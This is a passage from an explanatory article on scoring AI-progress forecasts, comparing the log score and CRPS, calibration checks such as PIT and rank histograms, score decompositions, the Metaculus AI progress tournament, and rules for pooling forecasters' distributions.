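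Both scores can give awkward results. For example, if two forecasters gave the actual date the same density, but one put the rest of the probability on the following year and the other put it on the 2090s, the log score would rate them equally. Most people who had to plan around the milestone would have preferred the first forecast.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes the opposite case, against the CRPS, with a pair of two-humped forecasts. In an AI version, forecaster E expects a milestone around 2027 if current methods suffice and around 2037 if they don't, and gives each case half the probability, with a standard deviation of one year around each date. Forecaster F's distribution has the same shape, but its humps are centered on 2032 and 2042. The milestone arrives in 2032, at the center of F's first hump. F gave that date more than 100,000 times the density that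 E did, yet E gets the better (lower) CRPS, 2.22 years against F's 2.62.

This happens because a forecast gets its best possible CRPS when the outcome falls on its median, and E's median is in the middle of its empty gap. Du shows that a forecast can put any number of times more density on the outcome than its rival and still get a worse CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery had recommended sensitivity to distance particularly for distributions with several peaks, so the example is a problem for the CRPS in the kind of case where they thought it was strongest.

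The example is consistent with propriety. If F's beliefs are right, the milestone comes around 2042 half the time, and E then scores much worse, with a CRPS of about 7.2 years against F's 2.6. A weather service can rely on such averages because it has thousands of cases, but someone scoring a single AI milestone can't, so Du's objection is stronger for AI than for weather.

The disagreement over A and B also comes from locality rather than from the logarithm. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the Python package scoringrules, describes a hybrid that replaces the Brier score at each deadline with the log score for the same yes-or-no forecast. A still wins under that hybrid, with a score of about 8.0 against 9.3 for B.

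### Tails, widths and zeros

For a normal forecast, when the outcome is far from the mean, the log score grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. The log score is also infinite if a forecaster gives the outcome a density of zero, and the forecaster's average then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Du quotes Reinhard Selten's complaint that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. Du accepts the infinite penalty, arguing that nobody should give zero to something that can happen.

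Metaculus notes that on yes-or-no questions, going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong. The Brier score worsens by only 0.018 if the forecaster is wrong. How much this difference should matter depends on the decisions at stake. The builder worried about frost acts once the probability passes a threshold. Mark Schervish showed that any proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted total of the losses of many such decision-makers, with the weights depending on their thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%, which suits people who would act on a small chance of something very bad.

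The two scores also penalise errors of width differently. Du compares forecasts with the correct centre, some too wide and some too narrow by the same factor. Under the log score, the average penalty is 0.81 for halving the true standard deviation and 0.32 for doubling it. Under the CRPS, the penalty for doubling is exactly twice that for halving. Du notes that this pattern isn't universal. Still, experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so the heavier penalty for narrowness is a serious point in favour of the log score. Machete compares forecasts whose errors in density are equal and opposite, and finds that the CRPS scores them equally, while the log score favours the more uncertain one. He recommends the log score for cases such as drought in Britain, where underestimating a rare event could leave people short of water.

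### Uncertain dates, fitted curves and lumps

The CRPS is much less sensitive than the log score to small errors in the outcome. Moving the outcome by three months changes the CRPS by at most three months. If the milestone in the running example had come at the start of 2027, A's CRPS would improve by 0.25 and A's log score by 0.66. The effect on the log score is larger for a narrower forecast. For a normal curve with a standard deviation of one month, moving the outcome from the centre to three months away worsens the log score by 4.5 points. Du proposes averaging the log score over the uncertainty in the outcome, or blurring the forecast by the same amount, which works if someone can say how large that uncertainty is.

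The log score also needs a density, which forecasters often don't supply. The normal and Cauchy curves in the previous section fitted the same quartiles, yet if the milestone came in 2050, the log score would be 6.34 with the normal curve and 5.36 with the Cauchy. The difference comes from the organiser's choice of curve. Ensembles have a similar problem, because the scorer has to estimate a density from a list of members. Jordan and colleagues warn that this estimate is fragile when the outcome falls in the tails, because the score may depend heavily on how much the scorer smooths the list. This is a large part of the practical case for the CRPS in weather forecasting, where forecasts come as ensembles.

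Some forecasts need a lump of probability on a single value, where a density doesn't exist. Rainfall has a lump at exactly zero, and a benchmark record has one at its current value and another at 100%. The CRPS handles lumps without any change. Forecasters can also exploit the log score by giving a continuous forecast for an outcome that takes only certain values. A benchmark of 50 equally weighted problems allows only 51 scores, so a forecaster can put a thin spike of density on each. Every time the forecaster halves the width of the spikes, the log score improves by 0.69, with no new knowledge of AI. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting competition in 2005. It can be fixed by asking for a probability for each of the 51 scores and taking the logarithm of the probability given to the actual score.

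### Years or log years, percent or log-odds

A scorer can measure the wait for a milestone in years or on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 years to 4 is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. This choice can change who gets the better CRPS. Suppose C's median wait is 3 years and D's is 12, and both forecasts are normal distributions on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.25. The milestone arrives after 6.5 years. Lower scores are better, so C wins in years, with 2.97 against D's 4.15. D wins in log years, with 0.47 against C's 0.63, because the actual wait was more than twice C's median, while D's median was less than twice the actual wait.

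Benchmark scores raise the same issue. If the best system reaches 95%, a nearly certain forecast of 98.5% is closer than one of 90% in percentage points, but farther away in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). This is because going from 95% to 98.5% cuts the number of failures by more than two-thirds, while going from 90% to 95% only halves it.

Differences in log score don't change when the scale does. Converting a density to a new scale multiplies it by a factor that depends on the outcome and not on the forecaster, so the factor cancels when a scorer subtracts one log score from another. D beats C by 1.78 in both years and log years. Switching from years to months would raise A's log score from 4.70 to 7.19, but B's would rise by the same amount. A log score therefore means little on its own, but a difference of 1.62 means that B gave the outcome about five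 times the density A did, whatever the units.

Du counts the instability as a reason to distrust the CRPS, and gives the example of wind. For a range of observed wind speeds, the CRPS ranking of two forecasts reverses when the scorer converts speed to power, which varies with the cube of speed. Du's conclusion seems too strong, because the ranking changes as a result of a change in how much each deadline counts. The CRPS weights all deadlines equally when time is measured in years, but in log years it weights a deadline t years away by 1/t, so a deadline one year away counts ten times as much as one ten years away. The scorer has to choose the weighting openly and before the outcome is known. The log score requires no such choice because it doesn't depend on deadlines.

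Units cause more trouble when a scorer adds up scores from different questions, because it makes no sense to add two years to five percentage points. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, met this problem with 6,761 expert forecasts from 49 studies in many fields. (They say that changing metres to centimetres multiplies the expected CRPS by 10,000, but the correct factor is 100 because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome.) They replaced the outcome with its PIT value v, which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome, and gave each forecast a score of ⅓ − v(1 − v).

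This has no units, but it measures something different from the CRPS. Outcomes that always fall at the 40% point get the same score as outcomes split evenly between the 40% and 60% points, so the measure misses a consistent bias. A forecaster whose outcomes all fall exactly on the median scores better than a perfectly calibrated one. Anyone could exploit this by keeping the same median and spreading the distribution over a million years. Nane and Cooke use the measure to test experts' statistical accuracy, but it shouldn't replace the CRPS for ranking forecasters.

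The usual alternative in meteorology is to divide by the score of a baseline forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper, although the problem fades with many independent questions. It is safer to divide each question's CRPS by a positive constant fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of the baseline forecast, because this keeps the score proper.

### Giving more weight to early arrivals

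A reader who fears an early milestone can build that concern into the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight w(x) inside the integral:

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² w(x) dx.

If w is 1 for deadlines up to the end of 2027 and 0 afterwards, A scores 1.19 years and B scores 0.88, so B does better. The score remains proper, but it is the same for any two forecasts that differ only at later deadlines.

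The weight has to apply to deadlines, not to outcomes. If we scored only the milestones that had arrived early, forecasters would do best by always predicting early arrival. The threshold-weighted score avoids this because it also counts milestones that don't arrive by 2027, and it penalizes forecasts that gave them a high probability of arriving by then.

Diks and colleagues proposed a counterpart for the log score in 2011. If the outcome falls in the period of interest, the forecaster gets the ordinary log score. If it falls outside, the score is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to everything outside, however it was distributed. Had the milestone come after 2027, A would have scored 0.07 and B 0.24. It came in 2026, so they keep their ordinary scores of 4.70 and 3.08. A's confidence could have given it an advantage of only 0.17 over B, but instead left it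 1.62 worse.

### When to use which

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so collecting more cases won't remove the need to choose a score.

The log score is the better choice for deciding whose view of AI progress to believe. A given difference in log score means the same thing on every question, and the score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that gave almost no probability to what happened. If B had bet at odds set from A's distribution, spreading the whole stake over the possible dates in proportion to B's own probabilities, B would have had about five times as much money once the milestone arrived. But the log score is only as reliable as the densities used to compute it, so it requires forecasters who have seen and approved their whole curve, outcomes dated more precisely than the curves are wide, and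 a published floor that prevents infinite penalties.

The CRPS is the better choice when forecasts arrive as quartiles, ensembles or lumpy distributions, or when the outcome's date is uncertain by months. It also suits planners, who care about deadlines and how far off a forecast was. The scorer should usually measure the wait for a milestone in log years, and benchmark scores near the ceiling in log-odds. Plain years let deadlines long after the milestone decide the result, as they did for A and B.

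Du recommends always including the log score, which is good advice wherever full curves exist, because calculating a second score takes almost no extra work. The organiser should still name the main score before any question resolves. Otherwise, A and B could each choose the score by which they won.

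## How can calibration and sharpness be checked?

Neither A nor B can tell from a score what to change. ECMWF's *A hydrologists guide to the CRPS* notes that a high CRPS can come from an ensemble that is too wide, too narrow or biased, or from an occasional member that is badly wrong. Meteorologists distinguish these faults by checking where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions over many cases.

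### Rank and PIT histograms

To check an ensemble, the scorer sorts its members and finds where the outcome falls among them. The five forecasts in the previous section (2027, 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2035) create six possible places for the outcome, and a milestone reached at 2026.75 falls in the first. If the outcome and the m members all come from the same distribution, each of the m + 1 places is equally likely, so a bar chart of the places over many questions should be roughly flat. Meteorologists call this chart a rank histogram. Three groups of researchers proposed it independently in 1996 and 1997.

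A continuous forecast has no members to count, so the scorer uses its PIT value F(y) instead. For the arrival at 2026.75, this value is 0.003 for A and 0.147 for B. A PIT value is at or below u exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's u-quantile. For a calibrated forecaster this happens with probability u, so PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Before pooling PIT values from different AI questions, a scorer needs to make sure that a high value has the same meaning for all of them. A low value means faster progress than expected if the question asked for a date, but slower progress if it asked for a benchmark score. Replacing the PIT value v for each date question with 1 − v makes high values mean faster progress than expected for both kinds of question.

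A forecast may also put a lump of probability on a single value. In the benchmark template above, the forecaster gave 3% to the record staying at 43%. If it does stay there, the forecast CDF jumps from 0 to 0.03 at the outcome, and the scorer should draw a random PIT value from that range. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, applies the same randomization to ensembles. If the outcome has rank r when ranked with the m ensemble members, and U is a random number between 0 and 1, then (r − 1 + U)/(m + 1) behaves like a PIT value. The scorer can then use any number of bins and compare panels of different sizes.

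### Reading the shapes

The table gives the share of milestones that would arrive in each quarter of the forecast distribution if forecasts and outcomes both follow normal curves.

| Forecasts | Earliest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the right standard deviation | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Twice the right standard deviation | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
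| Half a standard deviation too late | 43% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| One standard deviation too early or too late, equally often | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

The histogram is U-shaped when forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and hump-shaped when they are too wide. A consistent bias makes it slope. Here it is higher at the early end because the milestones came sooner than expected.

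The last row is also U-shaped, although those forecasts have the right width. Thomas Hamill warned about this in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). A forecaster who is too early on some kinds of question and too late on others should correct each bias, whereas one whose intervals are too narrow should widen them. Errors in the recorded outcomes can also distort the shape, so Hamill advises allowing for them. Du's method of blurring the forecasts can do that here too.

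People also see shapes that are only noise. Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to label 432 histograms as uniform or not. A simple rule matched four in five of their answers. It scales the bars so that a flat histogram has height 1, and rejects the histogram if the mean squared distance of the bars from 1 exceeds 0.1. With 100 outcomes, this rule would reject a calibrated forecaster about a third of the time with nine bins and about 5% of the time with five. With 20 outcomes, it would do so about 71% of the time with five bins and 33% with three. Heinrich advises against ever using two bins, because they can't distinguish forecasts that are too narrow from forecasts that are too wide.

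With only a few dozen AI questions, it is better to plot the sorted PIT values as a cumulative line than to bin them. If the forecasts are calibrated, the line should follow the diagonal. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the line and the diagonal. At the usual 5% significance level, it rejects calibration only if the gap exceeds about 29 percentage points with 20 outcomes, or 16 points with 69.

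### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. About half should fall inside the forecasters' central 50% intervals, which correspond to PIT values between 0.25 and 0.75.

If a forecaster is calibrated, the number of outcomes inside their 50% intervals on 20 independent questions varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. It falls between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time, so any count in that range is compatible with calibration. Many bad forecasters also land in that range. A forecaster whose intervals are half as wide as they should be captures only 26% of outcomes on average, but still has a 44% chance of capturing at least 6 out of 20. For a forecaster whose 50% intervals capture 35% of outcomes, that chance is 75%. Questions about AI progress are also correlated, which weakens the test further.

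A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals capture all 20 outcomes about 12% of the time, so capturing all 20 is poor evidence that the intervals were too wide.

### When forecasters gave only three quantiles

LEAP's panelists usually give only quartiles, so their exact PIT values are unknown. The scorer can still see which quarter of the distribution each outcome fell in and compare the counts with the table above, without fitting a curve. Half of ESPAI's respondents gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles instead, so their four regions should contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of outcomes. Dividing each count by its expected value makes the histogram flat for a calibrated forecaster.

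Suppose the four quarters contain 8, 3, 3 and 6 of 20 outcomes. These counts form a clear U, but they are still compatible with calibration. The standard chi-squared test takes the squared difference between each count and the expected 5, divides it by 5, and sums the results, giving 3.6. A calibrated forecaster would get a value at least that high about a third of the time. Coverage can be tested more directly by counting the outcomes inside the 50% interval. There are 6, which is just within the range compatible with calibration.

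As with the quartile score, the shape of the tails goes unchecked.

### Reliability diagrams at a fixed deadline

A forecaster may be calibrated overall but give poor probabilities for the deadline that matters to a planner. To check this, the scorer compares the forecasts' probabilities for that deadline with how often the milestones arrived in time. A reliability diagram plots these frequencies against the stated probabilities, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal.

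The traditional way to check calibration groups forecasts into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%. With few questions, a small change in the bin edges can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that needs no bins and assumes only that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as events given lower ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends this method because the results of older methods are sensitive to choices such as bin edges.

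An invented example with eight milestones and one deadline shows how it works:

| Stated probability | Arrived by the deadline? | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 0% |
| 10% | No | 0% |
| 20% | Yes | 50% |
| 30% | No | 50% |
| 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 60% | No | 50% |
| 80% | Yes | 100% |
| 90% | Yes | 100% |

The scorer sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, writes 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no", and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one. The milestone forecast at 20% arrived and the one at 30% didn't, so their values of 1 and 0 both become 50%. The same happens to the milestones forecast at 50% and 60%. The procedure then stops because no value is lower than the one before it.

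Each milestone should appear only once in such a diagram. If the scorer included several deadlines for the same milestone, one early arrival would count as a "yes" for every later deadline and look like several independent successes.

### Measuring sharpness

The usual measure of sharpness is the mean width of a forecaster's 50% or 90% intervals. A's 50% interval is 1.3 years wide and B's is 6.7. The median quartiles that LEAP's experts gave for the arrival of AGI are 26 years apart.

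The mean interval width can hide a lot of variation, so Gneiting and colleagues draw a box plot of the widths. For AI milestones, most of that variation may come from the questions, since intervals are wider for more distant dates. A scorer should therefore compare forecasters only on questions they all answered, or measure widths in log years.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A scorer can also divide the mean score itself into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy did this for the Brier score in 1973, and the same recipe works for the CRPS. Let S be the forecaster's mean score. Let R be the mean score after the scorer has used the outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts, and let B be the mean score from issuing the overall distribution of outcomes every time. Then

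S = (S − R) − (B − R) + B.

The first bracket is miscalibration, or how much the score would improve if the forecasts were recalibrated without changing their order. The second is discrimination, or how much the recalibrated forecasts gain by distinguishing one case from another. The last term, B, is uncertainty, which depends only on the outcomes, so the forecaster can't control it.

For the eight milestones, the mean Brier score is 0.175. Recalibration lowers it to 0.125, and always forecasting the overall frequency of 50% would give 0.250. Miscalibration is therefore 0.050 (0.175 − 0.125), discrimination is 0.125 (0.250 − 0.125) and uncertainty is 0.250.

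Both brackets tend to look too large in small samples, because the scorer recalibrates the forecasts on the same outcomes used to score them. If one of two milestones arrives, someone who ranked them by coin toss has an even chance of perfect discrimination. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies the split to yes-or-no predictions, therefore uses the split only as a description and bases its conclusions on the Brier score. It also compares the parts only within a single dataset, since uncertainty differs between datasets.

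For the CRPS, the difficulty is how to recalibrate a whole distribution. Hans Hersbach published a method for ensembles in 2000 that measures miscalibration directly. For the gap above the ℓ-th of m sorted members, it compares ℓ/m, the share of members below the gap, with o, roughly how often outcomes fall below the gap's midpoint. If g is the gap's average width, miscalibration is

Σ g (ℓ/m − o)².

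Leutbecher (2016) notes in *Ensemble Verification II* that this quantity is related but not identical to the rank histogram. Discrimination is what remains after the other two parts, and Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) object in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* that it can be negative.

Candille and Talagrand suggested in 2005 grouping identical forecasts and replacing each with the distribution of outcomes in its group. In practice forecasts are rarely identical, so a group usually contains one outcome. The recalibrated forecast then matches that outcome exactly, and the original forecast's whole CRPS counts as miscalibration.

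Arnold and colleagues solve this with an isotonic split, which extends the method in the eight-milestone example to whole distributions. If one forecast gives later dates than another at every probability level, its recalibrated version can't give earlier dates than the other's. The method selects the set of distributions with the best mean CRPS among all sets that respect this order, which ensures that none of the three parts is negative.

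Estimates of miscalibration can depend heavily on the method used. For ECMWF's one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. Miscalibration was 0.08 mm under a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method and 0.34 mm under the isotonic one. The isotonic estimate suggests that recalibration could remove almost half of the mean CRPS, while the other suggests there is little to fix.

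In the same study, the raw ensembles for four European cities discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated, and statistical correction improved their CRPS considerably. Scores worsened at longer horizons because discrimination fell. Statistical adjustment could likewise improve the forecasts of an AI panel with good discrimination but poor calibration. A panel with poor discrimination needs better information about which milestones will come first.

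The isotonic split can fail when distributions cross. Before November 2028, A gives a lower probability of arrival than B, and after that a higher one, so neither forecast is consistently later than the other. Two normal distributions cross unless they have the same standard deviation. If few forecasts can be put in order, recalibration again fits the outcomes almost perfectly. Arnold and colleagues handle crossings in the far tails by cutting off the tails, but A and B cross close to the middle of A's distribution.

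A set of AI questions may also mix dates with percentages, which makes the overall distribution of outcomes meaningless. For a mixed set, it is better to split the Brier score for one deadline or horizon. If forecasters gave quartiles for questions of the same kind, the scorer can split the pinball loss at each quartile separately. This avoids crossings, because a forecast at each level is a single number, but it doesn't test the distribution as a whole.

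### Opposite errors can produce a flat histogram

Hamill mainly warned that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat rank histogram. Gneiting and colleagues turned his example into a simulation. Each day, a master forecaster assigns the forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centred correctly but 30% too wide. The first two students' histograms slope in opposite directions and together make a shallow U. The third student's histogram has a hump that fills in the U, so the combined histogram looks flat.

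The PIT histogram is almost perfectly flat. In the long run, the share of PIT values below any level differs from the correct share by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated days, the 50% intervals contained 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contained 89.5%. Yet every forecast distribution was wrong, and the mean CRPS was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for an ideal forecaster.

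The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each subgroup, such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The scorer has to define the groups by something known before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues show why with a simulation of point forecasts, comparing a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts are always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean absolute error is 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist, so the extremist appears to be better.

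Separate histograms each contain fewer questions, and someone who tries enough groupings will find a pattern by chance. The organiser should choose the groups before any questions resolve.

A histogram can also be flat when the tails of the forecasts are wrong. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tests the tails in two steps. The first checks whether outcomes pass an extreme threshold as often as the forecasts implied, and the second checks whether the outcomes beyond the threshold follow the part of each forecast that lies beyond it. Restricting the forecasts as well as the outcomes to values beyond the threshold avoids the extremist problem. Three kinds of model for UK wind speeds failed the test. Training the models to do better in the tails improved their tail calibration but made their forecasts worse overall.

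For AI milestones, the first step could be to compare the number that arrived by an early date with the sum of their forecast probabilities. This test is weak when events are rare. If forecasters give 40 independent milestones a 5% chance each, two should arrive on average, but four or more will arrive 14% of the time even if the probabilities are correct.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

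Real AI forecasts showed opposite errors in a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Its 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed. He reversed the scale for measures on which lower numbers meant faster progress.

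The pooled PIT values passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for uniformity. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though by an amount consistent with no bias. The 95% confidence interval for the average PIT value on benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power or AI papers. In a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other three categories (p < 0.01).

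One possible reading is that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged. Prieto gives reasons to doubt this. The computing questions partly concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly ran numerical simulations and weren't always suited to AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the biases may not have lasted.

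The tournament's log scores had a mean of 0.701 and a median of 0.868 on Metaculus's scale, where higher is better and a flat forecast scores zero. The middle half of the scores fell between −0.165 and 1.502, and about 70% of forecasts beat the flat one. The mean for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The AI forecasts therefore seem much worse, despite the prize money, though it is unclear how much of the gap was due to forecasting skill because scores also depend on the width of each question's range. Scores had no detectable relationship with the time between closing and resolution, or with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100.

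Prieto also found that when forecasts were too bullish, they tended to be far too bullish. Outcomes below the forecast median were more likely to be below the 10% quantile than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five of these outcomes would be below the 10% quantile.

This is compatible with the uniformity test because that test is weak. For example, if 30 of the 69 outcomes were below the median and 16 of those were below the 10% quantile, 23% of outcomes would be below a quantile that should have 10% below it. That gap of 13 percentage points is less than the 16 needed for rejection. But a calibrated forecaster would expect only about 7 outcomes below the 10% quantile, and if the questions were independent, 16 or more would occur in only about one in a thousand tournaments. A check for overconfidence should therefore count the outcomes in each tail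 as well as test the whole distribution.

Prieto compared these results with those of a smaller Metaculus tournament from late 2019 and early 2020, in which AI safety experts and top Metaculus forecasters took part. It had 34 resolved questions, and he found no evidence of bias. For the 23 yes-or-no questions, he estimated how far the forecasts' log-odds should be stretched or shrunk to match the outcomes. His measure of overconfidence is 1 for a calibrated forecaster and lower for one whose probabilities are too close to 50%. His estimate was 0.483, which would mean that events given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time. The 95% interval ran from 0.145 to 1.001, so the forecasters may have been anywhere from severely underconfident to perfectly calibrated.

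## How should many distributions be combined into one?

Most published forecasts of AI progress combine many people's answers. The organiser turns each person's few numbers into a full curve and then merges the curves. The type of curve usually has little effect on the combined forecast, but the merging rule can have a large one. For forecasters A and B, the combined chance of an arrival by the end of 2026 is 3% or 11%, depending on the rule.

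### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. The gamma distribution suits waiting times because it covers only positive values and has a long right tail. Its two parameters are shape and scale. Respondents who were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for high-level machine intelligence. A gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and a median of 20 years puts those points at 4.9, 20 and 52.8 years, which is close enough for most purposes.

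A curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points, though, and it fits some respondents' answers badly. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest total squared gap between stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski objects that this method penalizes a gap of 5 percentage points no more near 99% than near 50%. As a result, the fit sometimes matched two points exactly and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later arrival from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

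Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the gamma fits had been acceptable. Other standard families, such as the Weibull, made little difference either.

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution if the outcome has both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They minimise the errors in the quantiles, so they measure each error in the question's own units rather than in probability. The choice of curve still matters when scoring individual forecasters, because errors in one person's tails are not averaged with hundreds of other curves.

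### Four ways to merge the curves

The linear pool averages probabilities. If forecaster i has the CDF Fᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pool is

F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x).

Quantile averaging averages dates instead. The combined 10% date is the average of everyone's 10% dates, and so on for every other probability. The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

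f(x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ.

The median of CDFs takes the middle forecaster's probability at each date. With two forecasters it equals the average, so the table shows only the other three rules, applied to A and B with equal weights. The scores are for an arrival at 2026.75, as before.

| | Mean | Standard deviation (years) | Chance by end of 2026 | CRPS (years) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2029.5 | 1.0 | 0.6% | 2.19 | 4.70 |
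| B alone | 2032.0 | 5.0 | 15.9% | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Linear pool | 2030.75 | 3.8 | 8.2% | 2.40 | 3.59 |
| Quantile averaging | 2030.75 | 3.0 | 10.6% | 2.56 | 2.91 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2029.6 | 1.4 | 3.1% | 2.08 | 3.35 |

The linear pool's variance is the average of the two variances, 13, plus 1.56 for the distance between the two centres. This gives a variance of 14.56 and a standard deviation of about 3.82. Quantile averaging of two normal curves gives another normal curve, whose centre is the average of the two centres and whose standard deviation is the average of the two standard deviations.

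The logarithmic pool averages precision, which is one divided by the variance. A's precision is 25 times B's, so A gets 96% of the influence over where the pool is centred, even though the two have equal weights. This is reasonable if A's curve is narrower because A knows more, but not if A is merely overconfident, as experts often are. The logarithmic pool also lets any one forecaster rule out an outcome by giving it a density of zero, because the pool multiplies the forecasters' densities together.

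The median is less sensitive to that kind of extreme answer. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities also gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. It holds because the median probability at date x is at least p exactly when a majority of forecasters give at least p by then. Those are the same forecasters whose p-quantile is no later than x, so the median p-quantile is also no later than x. The result can fail for an even number of forecasters if the organiser averages the two middle values. For example, with only A and B, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the dates is the quantile average.

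The median's weakness is that it can turn a narrow majority into a certainty. Suppose 51 of 101 forecasters are sure a milestone will arrive by 2040 and the other 50 are sure it won't. The linear pool gives 50.5%, while the median gives 100%. If one of the 51 changes their mind, the median drops to 0%.

Metaculus combines forecasts using the median on yes-or-no questions and the linear pool on numeric ones, and gives recent forecasts more weight. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), an analysis of a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting bots, the combined forecast has ranked among the top ten on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Median aggregation also improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

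### What these choices did to ESPAI's dates

Adamczewski recomputed the 2023 ESPAI results with the original method and with his own. The columns show when the combined probability reaches each level.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: gamma curves, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations: gamma curves, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

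The new 50% date is 26 years later than the old one for tasks and 37 years earlier for occupations. (His recomputed date for occupations, 2110, differs slightly from the published 2116.) Almost all of this change comes from combining the two questions. When he kept them separate, his curves and pooling rule gave 50% dates very close to the originals.

The pooling rule mainly changed the spread. The median probability started below the linear pool, which made the early percentiles later, and then overtook it, which made the late percentiles earlier. The effect was strongest for occupations, because one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 while another gave probabilities near one. A linear pool can't reach 80% until most of the sceptics' probabilities have risen, which for occupations took until 2843. The median reaches 80% when the middle forecaster's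 probability does, however sceptical the rest are.

Adamczewski judges that the pooling rule affects the numbers a lot and the curves affect them very little. But he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because it gives the same answer whether it is applied to probabilities or dates. He is more confident about combining the two questions. He argues that readers will quote a single date anyway, and found that six of the seven papers that cited either result mentioned only the one for tasks. This is a fair point about publicity, but the questions should stay separate for scoring, because the combined date, 2073, is not a forecast of either event as the survey defined it.

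He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event. It responds much more to extreme forecasts than an ordinary average. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have an average of 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the average is still about 5%, but the probability from the geometric mean drops to 1%.

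The geometric mean broke down on ESPAI because many respondents entered 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves came so close to those values that they were numerically indistinguishable. A single such forecast determines the combined result. When Adamczewski replaced everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the linear pool. So for these data, using the linear pool is about equivalent to disbelieving every forecast below 10% or above 90%. He thinks this goes too far, since half of the respondents had been asked for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

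### Why a linear pool of good forecasts is too wide

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated unless the forecasts agree. Suppose, for example, that a milestone's date depends on chip supply, algorithms and luck, which are independent and each contribute a variance of 1 squared year. One forecaster knows only about chips and the other only about algorithms. Each gives a calibrated forecast with a variance of 2, which comes from the two factors they don't know.

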